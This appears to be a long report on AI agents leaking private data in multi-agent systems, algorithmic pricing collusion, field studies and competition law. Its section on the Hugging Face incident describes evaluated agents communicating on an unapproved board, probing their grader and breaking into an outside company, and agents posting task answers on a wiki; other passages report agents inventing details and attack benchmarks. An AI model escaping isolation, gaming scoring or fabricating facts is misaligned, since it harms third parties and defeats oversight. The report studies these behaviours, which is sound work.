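Most of these leaks are oversharing between two agents of the same system, and no outsider sees the data. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish this from a breach of confidentiality, which they don't claim to have measured. They argue that oversharing still matters because data copied to more places is easier to steal or log by accident, and because some privacy laws also limit internal sharing. In the example of the hotels on one street, the same kind of message would go directly to another company's agent.

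### The violations that output checks miss

El Yagoubi and colleagues report that audits which look only at final outputs "miss 41.7% of violations". That figure is a share of all runs, including those with no violation. Out of every 1,000 runs, about:

- 272 leaked in the final output, whatever else they did.
- 417 had a clean output but leaked in a message or in memory.
- 311 didn't leak in any of these channels.

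An output audit would therefore catch 272 of the 689 leaking runs and miss the other 417, or about 60 per cent, so the headline figure understates how much such an audit would miss. The 41.7 per cent comes from a count of 2,076 runs. It also equals the share of runs that leaked anywhere (68.9 per cent) minus the share that leaked in the output (27.2 per cent), because the remaining leaking runs leaked only inside the system.

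The rates seem to depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. In a smaller test of four popular software frameworks, without any attacks, messages leaked in only 28 to 35 per cent of runs. Messages leaked in 69.3 per cent of the main test's attack-free runs, which contradicts El Yagoubi and colleagues' explanation that the main test's rate was higher because half of its scenarios included attacks. In another smaller set, used to test defences, final outputs leaked more often than the internal channels (48 per cent compared with 31). The finding that messages leak more than outputs is solid for the main test but may not hold everywhere.

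Their detection method first searches for unique marker strings planted in the data, then for recognisable formats such as card numbers. Finally, it uses a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to check whether the text paraphrases a protected item. This last stage matters most because about four in five of the leaks they classified were paraphrases, such as "is being treated for diabetes" in place of a diagnostic code.

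On 1,000 test passages, the full method wrongly flagged 4.8 per cent of the clean ones and missed about 7 per cent of the leaks. El Yagoubi and colleagues call their leak rates lower bounds because of the missed leaks, but false alarms raise the rates. If a run contained ten clean passages and errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 39 per cent. However, an expert who reviewed 100 of the detected leaks agreed that 94 were leaks, so false alarms probably account for little of the total.

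### Agents with lasting memories

In the *Loose Lips* experiments, each agent had a stored memory of its user and talked to an agent with a different user. Each of the ten fictional users had an average of 147 personal details, on topics such as health, money and relationships. The 49 tasks for each user included negotiating with a landlord and writing to an employer. Pairing each user with every other user gave 4,410 conversations for each combination of models and settings. The models were fairly small and came from two freely downloadable families, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1.

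The model Qwen3-8B read each conversation and marked which details the sender had fully stated. GPT-5's labels then determined which of those disclosures were improper. Sharma and colleagues give no error rate for either judge. They checked 50 examples by hand, but only to decide how many details to show Qwen3-8B at once. Qwen3-8B belongs to the same family as most of the senders it assessed, which makes comparisons between the two families less certain.

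Over six turns of conversation, the senders revealed between about 1 and 4 per cent of the details they should have kept to themselves. That sounds tiny next to 68.8 per cent, but the two figures measure different things. Sharma and colleagues count the share of improper details that leaked, while El Yagoubi and colleagues count the runs in which at least one did. A typical *AgentLeak* scenario has 26 items that the agents shouldn't share. If each had a 4.4 per cent chance of leaking, independently of the others, the share of runs with at least one leak would be

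$$1-(1-0.044)^{26} \approx 0.69.$$

Real leaks probably cluster, so this is a rough comparison, but the two studies may well have found similar behaviour.

The models that shared more of the details a task needed also leaked more. Llama 3.1 8B shared 26 per cent of the necessary details and 0.9 per cent of those that were improper to share. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B shared 41 per cent of the necessary details and 4.0 per cent of the improper ones. Sharma and colleagues conclude that capability and leakage are coupled, and that none of their models separated the two.

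But a model that shares more details of every kind will score higher on both measures, whatever its ability. The largest Qwen model, with 30 billion parameters, leaked less than the 4-billion-parameter ones and also shared fewer of the necessary details. The two measures don't always rise together. Llama 3.1 70B shared about as many necessary details as the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B (34 and 33 per cent), but it leaked 1.5 per cent of the details that were improper to share, compared with 2.2 per cent for the Qwen model.

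With no privacy instruction, the leak rate of the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B rose from 1.6 per cent in one-turn conversations to 4.9 per cent in six-turn conversations. The reasoning version of Qwen3-8B leaked about 2.4 per cent in both cases, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed below 1 per cent. In the six-turn conversations, nearly every model leaked most in the first turn or two. On average, how much a model leaked barely depended on which model it was talking to.

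### What secrecy costs in coordination

Keeping everything private would stop the leaks but prevent much of the agents' work. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures this trade-off with a scheduling task. Five agents each manage a private calendar with 16 slots, and they have to schedule five meetings one after another, with three participants in each. Agents can move some existing appointments, but each move carries a penalty. A solver with access to every calendar calculates the schedule with the lowest total penalty, and comparing the agents' schedule with it shows how much unnecessary disruption they cause.

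To measure leaks, Zou and colleagues ask each agent after every meeting how its beliefs about the others' calendars have changed. The strongest possible change towards the truth about one slot counts as one slot leaked, and changes in the wrong direction count as zero. The researchers then subtract five slots to allow for what any scheduling has to reveal. This method relies on agents reporting their own beliefs. A separate language model that read the messages found more leakage overall, so the researchers treat their figures as lower bounds.

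They also ran simple scheduling programs without language models, which show the trade-off more clearly. When every appointment cost the same to move:

- A program that sent one participant everybody's full list of costs scheduled all the meetings.
- A program that proposed one slot at a time and accepted only yes or no scheduled 62 per cent.
- A program that offered at most two slots at a time and gave up early scheduled 46 per cent.

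But beyond a certain point, revealing more private data did not improve the schedules. A fourth program revealed about twice as much as the one that sent full costs, and its schedules were nearly the same.

Among the language models, leaking more didn't reliably lead to more scheduled meetings either. In the same setting, DeepSeek V4 Pro leaked 19 slots per game and scheduled 90 per cent of its meetings, while Qwen 3.6 Plus leaked 10 and scheduled 93 per cent. GPT-5.4 Mini leaked only 5 and scheduled 83 per cent.

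The kind of information an agent withholds seems to matter more than the amount. When some appointments were more disruptive to move than others, GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned its own disruption or constraints in 6.3 per cent of the messages Zou and colleagues examined, compared with 29.2 per cent for other models. Its games had the most unnecessary disruption and shared it least evenly. Llama 4 Maverick leaked even less and did best on both measures, but it scheduled only 77 per cent of its meetings, and unscheduled meetings add no disruption.

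In these tests, no agent revealed why a slot was taken. In an earlier set of 36,858 messages, 35 revealed a personal description, such as a medical appointment. Some messages in that set came from games in which one agent probed the others for information. These results are encouraging for the traveller, but her treatment times could give her away even without a description.

*PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that belong to two different owners, often companies, and must produce something together while following written secrecy rules. The researchers used a keyword search and a language model to judge whether each message broke a rule, and checked some of the scores themselves. When GPT-5.1 opened the conversation, the agents completed the task in 71 per cent of cases and kept every secret in 74 per cent, but did both in only 54 per cent. When any of the other three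 models opened it, they did both in 19 to 30 per cent.

With the rules, task success fell by about 10 percentage points when GPT-5.1 or Claude 4.5 Sonnet opened the conversation, but rose slightly for Llama 3.3 and by 7 points for Qwen3-32B. A score that gives credit for partly finished tasks fell for all four models.

Secrecy rules also led some agents to invent details, which accounted for 41 per cent of the task failures in the cases that Park and colleagues sampled. For example, a hotel agent that may not reveal the hotel's occupancy could make up a number instead of declining to answer. The booking agent would then plan around a false figure, although nobody had meant to deceive it.

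### When a participant lies

*CalBench* assumes that agents report truthfully. A dishonest agent could claim that every inconvenient slot was blocked and leave the others to rearrange their schedules. The others couldn't check the claim without seeing that agent's private calendar.

A false claim can gain credibility as it spreads. Suppose the Station's agent falsely tells the booking agent that the Harbour is closed for repairs. The booking agent stores this and later repeats it to the traveller's assistant, which now has the claim from a neutral party, with no sign that it came from a competitor. Errors can also spread without a lie. In one *CalBench* game, an agent moved a meeting without telling the other participants, and the next three rounds of scheduling failed.

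*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests how teams of four agents cope with hostile interference. The benchmark has 300 attack cases and 100 harmless tasks across education, law, finance, healthcare and news. Some attacks come through the user's request or material the agents read. In others, one agent produces nonsense, two contradict each other to stall the work, or several cooperate towards a harmful goal. The tests cover ten models and three ways of organising a team, including one in which a lead agent directs the rest.

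An attack typically succeeds if the team takes a harmful action, which the benchmark simulates with a harmless stand-in. Kavathekar and colleagues also score how well the team does ordinary work, since agents that refused every request would be safe but useless. They conclude that these teams are highly vulnerable. The benchmark measures harmful actions in general, so it doesn't show how much more data leaks when an agent is compromised.

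El Yagoubi and colleagues report that about 80 per cent of attacks succeeded, but they count an attack as successful if any sensitive item escapes through any channel. Messages also leaked sensitive data in 69 per cent of runs without an attack, so many of these leaks would probably have happened anyway.

### Protections and their price

The *AgentLeak* team tested several protections, and their results differ greatly between final outputs and internal channels:

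| Protection | Leaks in final outputs | Leaks in messages and memory | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy instruction | 48% → 19% | 31% → 29% | Not reported |
| Filter on final outputs | 48% → 1% | 31% → 31% | Not reported |
| Filter on messages and memory | 8.2% → 8.1% | 31.5% → 2.4% | 78.6% → 73.9% |
| No sharing of sensitive data at all | Not reported | Not reported | Fell to 35–65% |

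Privacy instructions are the easiest protection to add, but they are unreliable. Sharma and colleagues say that a privacy instruction cut leaks by about 61 per cent on average with almost no loss in task performance. This is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models, where the largest drop was 2 percentage points and the Llama models and both versions of Qwen3-8B changed by 0.2 points or less. An instruction to complete the task at all costs raised leakage by 39 per cent. In *PAC-BENCH*, the share of cases in which every secret was kept fell by 14 points when the privacy instructions were removed, but asking the models to reason about privacy step by step worked no better than the ordinary instructions.

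The filter on messages and memory looks much better. It removed any item that the task didn't require and lowered task success by about 5 points, mostly in scenarios where the agents had a legitimate need to share data. The test covered only 120 scenarios, so the true drop could plausibly be from 1 to 8 points. Because the test filtered messages and memory together, we also can't tell how much memory limits alone would achieve.

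One advantage of such a filter is that a single owner can install it. The company behind the traveller's assistant can check outgoing messages without help from the other three deployers. However, deciding what to let through is difficult. In *AgentLeak*, experts had listed the necessary items for every scenario in advance, which nobody can do for an assistant whose main attraction is handling unforeseen requests.

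A filter that checks one message at a time would also miss the mosaic effect. The clinic's street, the late check-outs and the breakfast would each pass, because each is needed for its own request. Fixed message formats have the same weakness, although they prevent an agent from volunteering a diagnosis. The simple programs in *CalBench* can't reveal why a slot is taken, because their messages have no place for a reason.

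### Leaked business data

Business secrets can leak in the same way as medical ones. In *AgentLeak*'s corporate scenarios, agents were supposed to protect items such as pay, proprietary information and business strategy. In about 54 per cent of runs of these scenarios, they leaked at least one protected item in an output, a message or memory.

Suppose a group needs twenty rooms and the Station has only five left. The booking agent asks the Harbour's agent for the other fifteen and explains why. The explanation is helpful, but it breaches the Station's confidence by revealing that the Station is nearly full. The Harbour can then safely charge more.

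If this happens regularly, it could make collusion possible where it wasn't before. Booking figures can expose a secret price cut, and hotels that notice each other's cuts need less patience to keep rates high.

In the earlier set of *CalBench* messages, Zou and colleagues found nearly 1,200 cases in which agents built on two Google models told a third party about another agent's costs or appointments. When colleagues are arranging a meeting, this is mostly a privacy problem. But a booking agent that did the same would pass cost information between competing hotels, even if the hotels' own agents never exchanged a message.

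A single leak can also make competition fiercer. If the Harbour learns that the Station loses money on any room below 95 euros, it might charge 94 and take most of the street's guests. Leaks are more likely to support collusion when they are frequent and run in both directions, because each hotel can then watch the other.

However, protections against leaks may not help the guests. A filter blocks only what its owner wants blocked, and both hotels might be happy to exchange occupancy figures every evening. The exchange would then breach nobody's confidence, but the guests would still pay higher prices because of it. A hotel that did want secrecy would need a filter designed to catch occupancy figures, since one that looks for diagnoses and card numbers would let "we have five rooms left" through.

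None of these benchmarks tests whether prices rise when a pricing agent receives leaked figures. The closest evidence is from the pricing experiments, where Bichler and colleagues roughly halved the markup by hiding the rival's price. Microsoft Research's *Quantifying and Mitigating Emerging Risks in Multi-Agent Collaboration* is a project to study privacy leaks and collusion in the same simulated environment, but its description contains no results. Leaked occupancy or cost data would probably raise prices in some markets, but nobody can yet say by how much.

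## What has been observed in real markets and systems

Researchers know the competitive price in a simulated market because they chose the demand formula, but they don't know it in a real one. Economists who study real markets therefore compare firms that use pricing software with firms that don't. Clark and Ershov (2023) explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* why this is difficult. Firms rarely announce that they have adopted the software. Adopters may also differ from other firms in ways that affect prices. For example, a well-run hotel might both buy the software and fill its rooms at higher rates. And if the software raises profits, it may do so by predicting demand better, which requires no cooperation with rivals.

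The field studies below mostly concern software that is older than today's language-model agents.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in Germany in 2017. Its developers say that the programs learn from past prices, sales and costs, and that most buyers let them run without human intervention. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to stations' margins, the gap between the retail and the wholesale price.

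German fuel stations have had to report every price change to a government unit in real time since 2013, and apps pass the prices on to drivers. These reports gave the researchers unusually good data. They also let each station's software track its rivals' prices almost perfectly.

The data don't show which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour. They looked at how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to oil prices and to the local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017. In a 2021 draft covering every station in the country from 2016 to 2018, Assad and colleagues used three measures instead of four and classed about 30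 per cent as adopters.

Better-run stations might adopt the software first, which would make it hard to separate the software's effect on margins from the manager's. The researchers therefore used each brand's adoption rate to predict whether its stations adopted, and estimated the effect on margins from that prediction. If most of a brand's stations adopted the software, headquarters probably supported it, perhaps with subsidies like those brands had earlier given for electronic payment. A talented manager at one station has little influence over that support. The estimate would still be misleading if the brands that promoted the software also changed their pricing policy in some other way in the same months.

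Clark and Ershov report that adopting the software raised margins by roughly 15 per cent on average, but that stations without local competitors saw no significant gain. That is the best reason to think the software affected competition, because a program that only predicted demand better should have helped those stations too. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40 per cent higher where every station had adopted the software than where none had, but they didn't rise where only some had. According to the 2021 draft, prices rose by 4 cents a litre, or 2 euros on a 50-litre tank, in two-station markets where both stations adopted.

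Where every station had adopted, each also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately with its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. In the draft, margins began to climb only about a year after both stations had adopted. Assad and colleagues take this to mean that the programs gradually learned that undercutting is unprofitable.

Software that matched every price cut within minutes would also make undercutting pointless, even if it had learned nothing. But margins should then have risen almost at once, so the delay favours the learning explanation. The delay isn't proof, because owners may have handed control to the software only gradually. The researchers couldn't observe which program each station used, or whether local rivals had bought the same one. They say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the petrol brands or software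 firms.

### Rents set with shared software

If the Harbour and the Station buy their rates from the same supplier, the supplier can choose both rates based on both hotels' profits. Economists call coordination between rivals through a common supplier a hub-and-spoke arrangement. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) looked for signs of it in American apartment buildings.

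YieldStar and LRO were the dominant programs in that market. RealPage, later the defendant in a US antitrust case, owned YieldStar and bought LRO in December 2017. Calder-Wang and Kim recorded by hand which management companies used which program, using sources such as press releases and industry surveys. They matched these records with data on rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used pricing software. The Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), gives a similar share for RealPage's programs alone.

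The software sometimes benefited tenants. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings that used it lowered their rents and filled more flats than similar buildings nearby, which wouldn't happen if the program were built only to keep rents high. In the recovery from 2014 to 2016, the same buildings charged more and had more empty flats, but this doesn't show whether the software was coordinating landlords or reacting quickly to rising demand, since either would raise rents.

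The share of neighbours using the same program is more informative. Users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy in neighbourhoods where more buildings ran the same software, whereas the share running the other program made no significant difference. Quick reactions alone can't explain this, because they should move rents and occupancy in the same direction as the share grows. Local costs that happened to rise in those neighbourhoods could still explain it, however, so Calder-Wang and Kim built a more formal test:

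1. From renters' choices in ten cities, they estimated how many tenants a building loses when it raises its rent, and which other buildings those tenants move to.
2. They used this to calculate the markup each building would charge if its software maximised that owner's profit alone, and the markup if it maximised the joint profit of everybody using the same program.
3. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gave two different estimates of the building's costs.
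4. A building's costs shouldn't vary with things that affect only the competition it faces. The better theory is the one whose implied costs vary less in this way.

The test favoured joint profit maximisation among YieldStar's users and among LRO's users before the merger. It found no significant sign of coordination between the two groups. It also gave no significant result for the merged company, perhaps because RealPage, by its own account, kept the two databases separate.

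It is easy to see why landlords would gain from coordinating. An appendix from the Council of Economic Advisers quotes estimates from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study. A typical building that raised its rent by 1 per cent alone would lose about 4.8 per cent of its demand. If every building raised its rent by 1 per cent, total demand would fall by only about 1.9 per cent. (The Council built its own calculation on these estimates, so its calculation isn't independent evidence of harm.)

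Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination raised rent by an average of $25 a month per affected flat in 2019. They put the total at about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month across their figure of 4.2 million flats comes to about $1.26 billion.

An article from the business publisher PYMNTS, drawing on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, suggests that 25 dollars is small because apartment buildings are nearly full. Guests who find the Station too expensive can't switch to the Harbour if it has no free rooms. The two hotels then hardly compete, so they have less to gain by coordinating. On this argument, the same software could do more harm in a market with much spare capacity.

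Calder-Wang and Kim's test compares only two theories, and another might explain the data better than either. Landlords who learn from pooled data may change their rents without colluding. If two hotels learned from a shared program that a large conference was coming, each would charge more even if it cared only about its own profit. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to separate the effect of shared information from that of collusion. Calder-Wang and Kim also had no access to the programs, and they say they can't explain how the coordination arises or judge whether it is legal.

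### Companies that hire people for AI pricing

Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The rise of AI pricing*, searched nearly all online job advertisements across the US economy from 2010 to early 2024 for posts that contained the word "pricing" and required AI skills. About 24,000 of the 2.7 million pricing jobs in the data required AI skills, but their share grew more than tenfold over the period.

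The researchers linked the advertisements to the accounts of listed companies. For each percentage-point rise in the AI share of a company's pricing jobs, its markup grew by about 0.26 per cent more between 2010 and 2023. A company whose share went from zero to 10 per cent would have raised its markup by about 2.6 per cent more than a similar company that hired nobody for AI pricing. The estimate is statistically significant only after the researchers adjust for what the companies were like in 2010.

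This is a correlation, so AI pricing may not be the cause. Companies that were already larger and more productive in 2010 were more likely to adopt AI pricing later. The adjustments account for some differences between companies, but a company whose market position was improving for other reasons might have both hired more specialists and raised its prices.

The measure also misses the kind of adoption that the other two studies examined, because a petrol station that buys a finished program doesn't need to advertise for a machine-learning engineer. By contrast, *Who Uses AI for Pricing?* (2026), a Kansas City Fed bulletin by two of the researchers and a colleague, reports that the consultancy Deloitte posted the most AI pricing jobs. Some of the people hired for those jobs may well work on other companies' prices.

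Adams and colleagues explain their result without collusion. Their model has a single seller with no rivals, which uses AI to learn what different customers would pay. The Harbour could raise its average rate in the same way if its software found that business travellers accept 140 euros on Tuesdays. So the study shows that markups and AI pricing have grown together, but it isn't evidence that pricing software weakens competition.

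### What language-model agents have decided

Nothing comparable exists yet for language models. Keppo and colleagues write that companies started using them for pricing too recently to have generated public data at scale. The available evidence is mostly descriptions of individual projects.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI safety. The agent decided what to stock, what to charge, and when to restock or drop an item. The shop lost money. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, employees persuaded the agent to sell them tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value.

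In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the shopkeeper a manager, another agent with a tool for setting targets. Discounts then fell by about 80 per cent, as The Decoder reports, and the shop became profitable. Customers paid more after the two agents began exchanging messages, but this was ordinary management, since both agents worked for the same shop and no rival's agent was involved in pricing in either phase.

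Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had agents on both sides of every sale. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and an agent then traded on each employee's behalf in a shared message channel. The agents chose what to offer, made counteroffers and closed deals without consulting anyone. They agreed on 186 sales worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

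Anthropic ran three more versions of the market in which trades didn't count. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, which is a lot when the median price was $12. The same seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

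People with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. They rated their deals as fair as everyone else did, and 11 of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other preferred what Haiku got them. This suggests that customers may not report collusion, because a guest who can't tell that her agent bargained badly is unlikely to notice that she overpaid for a room.

*Project Deal* provides little evidence about price-fixing. Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive, and most sellers offered different second-hand goods, so they had no direct rival to agree a price with.

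Larger companies have also started to use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, a very large Chinese second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. According to Keppo and colleagues, Delta's tool helps determine a portion of the airline's domestic ticket prices. It is unclear whether the software sets those fares itself or recommends them to an employee, which matters if two airlines' fares later rise together. For Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, it is also unclear what portion of prices the AI helps determine.

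None of these accounts describes rival firms' language-model agents colluding over prices. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since hardly anyone could have seen it. PYMNTS's *When Two AI Agents Talk* points out that sellers' algorithms leave public prices that an authority can examine. Agents that bargain privately, for example over the last seat on a flight, could reach a cartel-like result without leaving any record.

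### The attack on Hugging Face

Deployed agents have coordinated in ways that broke their designers' rules. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating its agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they communicated with each other and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on events from 7 to 13 July. According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI hadn't approved. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. At least one refused,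 and METR reports that it had described another agent's actions as malicious.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the program that scored their answers worked. OpenAI had earlier said that they wanted to steal the solutions to a benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Both explanations depend on interpreting the agents' transcripts, and noze reports that 7 per cent of those examined were spoofed. Spoofing could also undermine proposals to police collusion by reading agents' logs. The investigators also relied on OpenAI for access. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, but a reader on LessWrong criticised the terms of access as extremely restrictive.

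This was collusion by Motwani and colleagues' definition, because the agents coordinated in a way their designer hadn't intended, and this harmed a company outside the evaluation. It wasn't collusion in the economic sense, because it involved no rival firms or prices. More than half of the agents joined in, but they all belonged to OpenAI, so this doesn't show how agents with competing owners would behave.

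The incident does matter for one proposed remedy. A booking service that bans messages between rival hotels' agents assumes it can keep those agents apart, but OpenAI meant to keep 1,200 agents apart and failed.

Another case came to light in September. In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (2026), Sydney Von Arx and colleagues report about 18,000 posts on a small German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents shared answers to their tasks, which the researchers believe went against their developers' intentions. The researchers think these were different agents from the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

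### What agents gave away

Some of the information in these cases leaked because agents chose to include it in messages to recipients who shouldn't have had it. This kind of leak happens while all the software works as built. By contrast, an ordinary software fault, such as the booking service leaving its database open to the internet, could let strangers read the traveller's records whether or not any agent was running.

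The wiki posts are a large leak of this kind, although the leaked material was answers to tasks. The attack on Hugging Face belongs in neither group, because the agents broke in rather than receiving something another agent had volunteered.

*Project Deal* has a milder example that is closer to the traveller's situation. An agent advertising for a bicycle said that its owner could spend up to 100 dollars. The seller's agent then suggested about 75 dollars for a ten-year-old folding bicycle that needed repairs, and the two settled on 65. The disclosure may have cost the buyer nothing, because Anthropic had given everybody the same 100 dollars. A traveller would lose more money if her assistant opened with the most she could pay.

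Other agents in *Project Deal* invented personal details. One explained a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Such details reveal nothing about the owner, but the other side cannot tell they are false.

Anthropic also suggests that trade between companies' agents might lead to attempts to make agents reveal information they shouldn't. None of these cases provides a leak rate that can be compared with those from *AgentLeak*.

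### Field and laboratory compared

The rise in German margins is close to some of the laboratory results when both are expressed as percentages. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 agents given the instructions that led to lower prices had a margin over cost nearly 50 per cent above the competitive one (0.69 compared with 0.47). German stations' margins rose by almost 40 per cent in markets where all stations had adopted pricing software. The comparison is rough because the German figure is measured against the stations' earlier margins, which may already have been above the competitive level.

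The German petrol stations responded to price cuts more visibly than the GPT-4 agents, which barely reacted. The field data show that stations match each other's price cuts, but not whether a station ends up worse off for cutting, because researchers can't force a real station to lower its price for a day and see how its neighbour responds.

Keppo and colleagues see another parallel between their experiments and the German finding that margins rose only where every local station had adopted pricing software. When they paired a language model with a Q-learning program, prices were 2 per cent above the competitive level if the program had stopped learning and 8 per cent above it if the program was still learning, compared with 22 per cent for two language models. They suggest that incompatible programs can't interpret each other's signals. That may be right, but the German stations without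 the software probably used people or simple rules to set prices, not a different learning program. Nobody knows whether neighbouring stations that adopted software used the same kind, so the German result doesn't show that a variety of programs would protect drivers from higher prices.

The rent study seems to support using a variety of programs more directly, because it found coordination among landlords who used the same program but not between landlords who used different ones. But in Lee's experiment, mixing models from different companies didn't lower prices on average. These results are compatible because Lee's agents could affect each other only through prices, while landlords with the same program shared a supplier that could take all of their profits into account. The separation between suppliers may have protected tenants, rather than any difference in how the programs worked.

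Experience with older software may be least useful for predicting how quickly margins would rise if petrol stations switched to language models. In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only after about a year. Language models don't need that training period, so the delay might shrink to weeks, but they might also do worse than software built for petrol prices. No field study has tested either possibility.

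None of these studies has observed what happens to real prices when rivals' agents can message each other, or when one agent receives another's confidential figures. Researchers could detect even the older pricing software mainly because Germany makes petrol stations publish every price and because some landlords' software suppliers advertised who their customers were. Clark and Ershov propose that competition authorities carry out a census of pricing software in petrol retailing, to find out who uses it and whether neighbouring stations use the same program. A census of hotels would also have to record whether a language model sets the room rate or only suggests it, and what each hotel's agent can read about neighbouring hotels.

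## What courts and competition authorities have concluded

High prices rarely break competition law by themselves. The law generally punishes rivals for agreeing not to compete, so a court examining the rise in German petrol margins would also ask how it came about. If each station's software had learned separately that undercutting rivals is unprofitable, there might be no agreement to punish.

### What counts as an agreement

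In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Judge Carlos Bea (2025), in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, an appeal about hotel-pricing software, sets out how courts apply it. They look for an agreement, which may be express or tacit. (In law, a tacit agreement is a real agreement that nobody put into words, whereas economists' tacit collusion involves no agreement at all.) They then ask whether it restrains trade unreasonably, and the test depends on who made it:

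- A horizontal agreement is between competitors. If they fix prices or divide a market, the agreement is illegal *per se*, which means that nobody has to prove it did harm.
- A vertical agreement is between firms at different points in a supply chain, such as a software company and a hotel. Courts examine its actual effect on the market under what they call the rule of reason.
- A hub-and-spoke conspiracy combines the two. Several competitors deal with the same supplier and also have an understanding with one another, which lawyers call the rim.

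European Union law prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In a concerted practice, firms knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition, even if they never agree on terms. If the Harbour's manager tells the Station's manager what she plans to charge in August, and he takes this into account, that can be a concerted practice. UK law has a similar prohibition.

Neither system forbids a hotel from watching a neighbouring hotel's rates. Lexgo's *Agentic AI*, a Belgian legal commentary, notes that purely parallel conduct isn't unlawful in itself, but that authorities have always struggled to distinguish it from illegal price signalling. So a court probably wouldn't find an agreement between two hotels if their agents kept rates at 130 euros only by watching and responding to each other's published rates. The law tolerates such reactions because they can also benefit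 guests, as when a hotel drops its rate to 95 euros to match its neighbour.

### From human cartels to autonomous collusion

The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), a blog post from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, adopts a scale by the legal scholars Ezrachi and Stucke. It runs from cartels that people create to collusion that nobody intended. Applied to the hotels, it looks like this:

| Role of the software | On the hotels' street | Legal position |
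|---|---|---|
| Carries out a human cartel | The managers agree on 130 and have their agents hold it | Illegal |
| Acts as a hub | Both hotels send private booking data to one supplier, which recommends both rates | Illegal if the hotels have an understanding; in the UK, the indirect exchange of data can be illegal too |
| Reacts predictably | Each hotel installs software that follows price rises and punishes cuts | Illegal only if this amounts to an agreement or concerted practice |
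| Colludes autonomously | Each owner asks only for profit, and the agents learn to hold 130 | Unsettled, and probably lawful if the agents only watch prices |

Agents that exchange messages are hard to place in the table. If the owners told their agents to negotiate a price floor, the agents are carrying out a human cartel. But if the Harbour's agent proposed 130 without instructions and the Station's agent accepted, the messages would look like proof of an agreement, even though no person at either hotel knew about it.

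### Cartels that used software

In 2015, David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon Marketplace, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with other sellers and agreed to pay a $20,000 fine. The sellers had agreed on prices and used pricing software to keep to them. Topkins had written some of the code.

In a related case in 2016, the CMA found that two online poster sellers, Trod and GB eye, had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used software to carry out the agreement. Trod paid a fine of about 163,000 pounds. GB eye, which had reported the arrangement, was not fined.

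Both cases ended with a finding or an admission of guilt, so they establish that using software to carry out a cartel is no defence. They settle little about AI agents, because people had made the agreements before any program acted on them.

### Rivals' private data in one program

RealPage, whose rent-setting programs Calder-Wang and Kim studied, settled a civil case with the US Justice Department in November 2025. Daniel Glad, in *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech from May 2026, describes the settlement. Glad heads the Department's criminal antitrust enforcement. According to him, RealPage must:

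- use only rental data that is at least twelve months old;
- report rents for no area smaller than a state;
- accept a monitor appointed by the court;
- follow a written compliance policy that the Department has approved;
- cooperate in the Department's continuing case against landlords.

The age limit makes sense in the repeated game because collusion is harder to sustain when price cuts take longer to detect. If a hotel needed 365 nights to discover a rival's secret price cut, collusion would require a nightly discount factor of about 0.998 instead of 0.5. Two hotels that discounted the future at only 5 per cent a year would still meet that condition, but not if there were also a one in 500 chance each night that the arrangement would end for some other reason. Landlords can still see one another's current advertised rents, though, which the settlement can't delay.

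Glad stresses that the settlement doesn't ban the software or algorithmic pricing in general. The court did not rule on whether RealPage broke the law, because the case ended before trial. Glad describes the judgment as entered, but he cites the proposed version from 24 November 2025.

In December 2024, a district court in Seattle went a little further in a private case, *Duffy v. Yardi Systems*. It refused to dismiss the case, holding that a claim of algorithmic price-fixing could fall under the *per se* rule. The ruling only allowed the plaintiffs to continue, and they still had to prove their claims.

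### The hotels on the Las Vegas Strip

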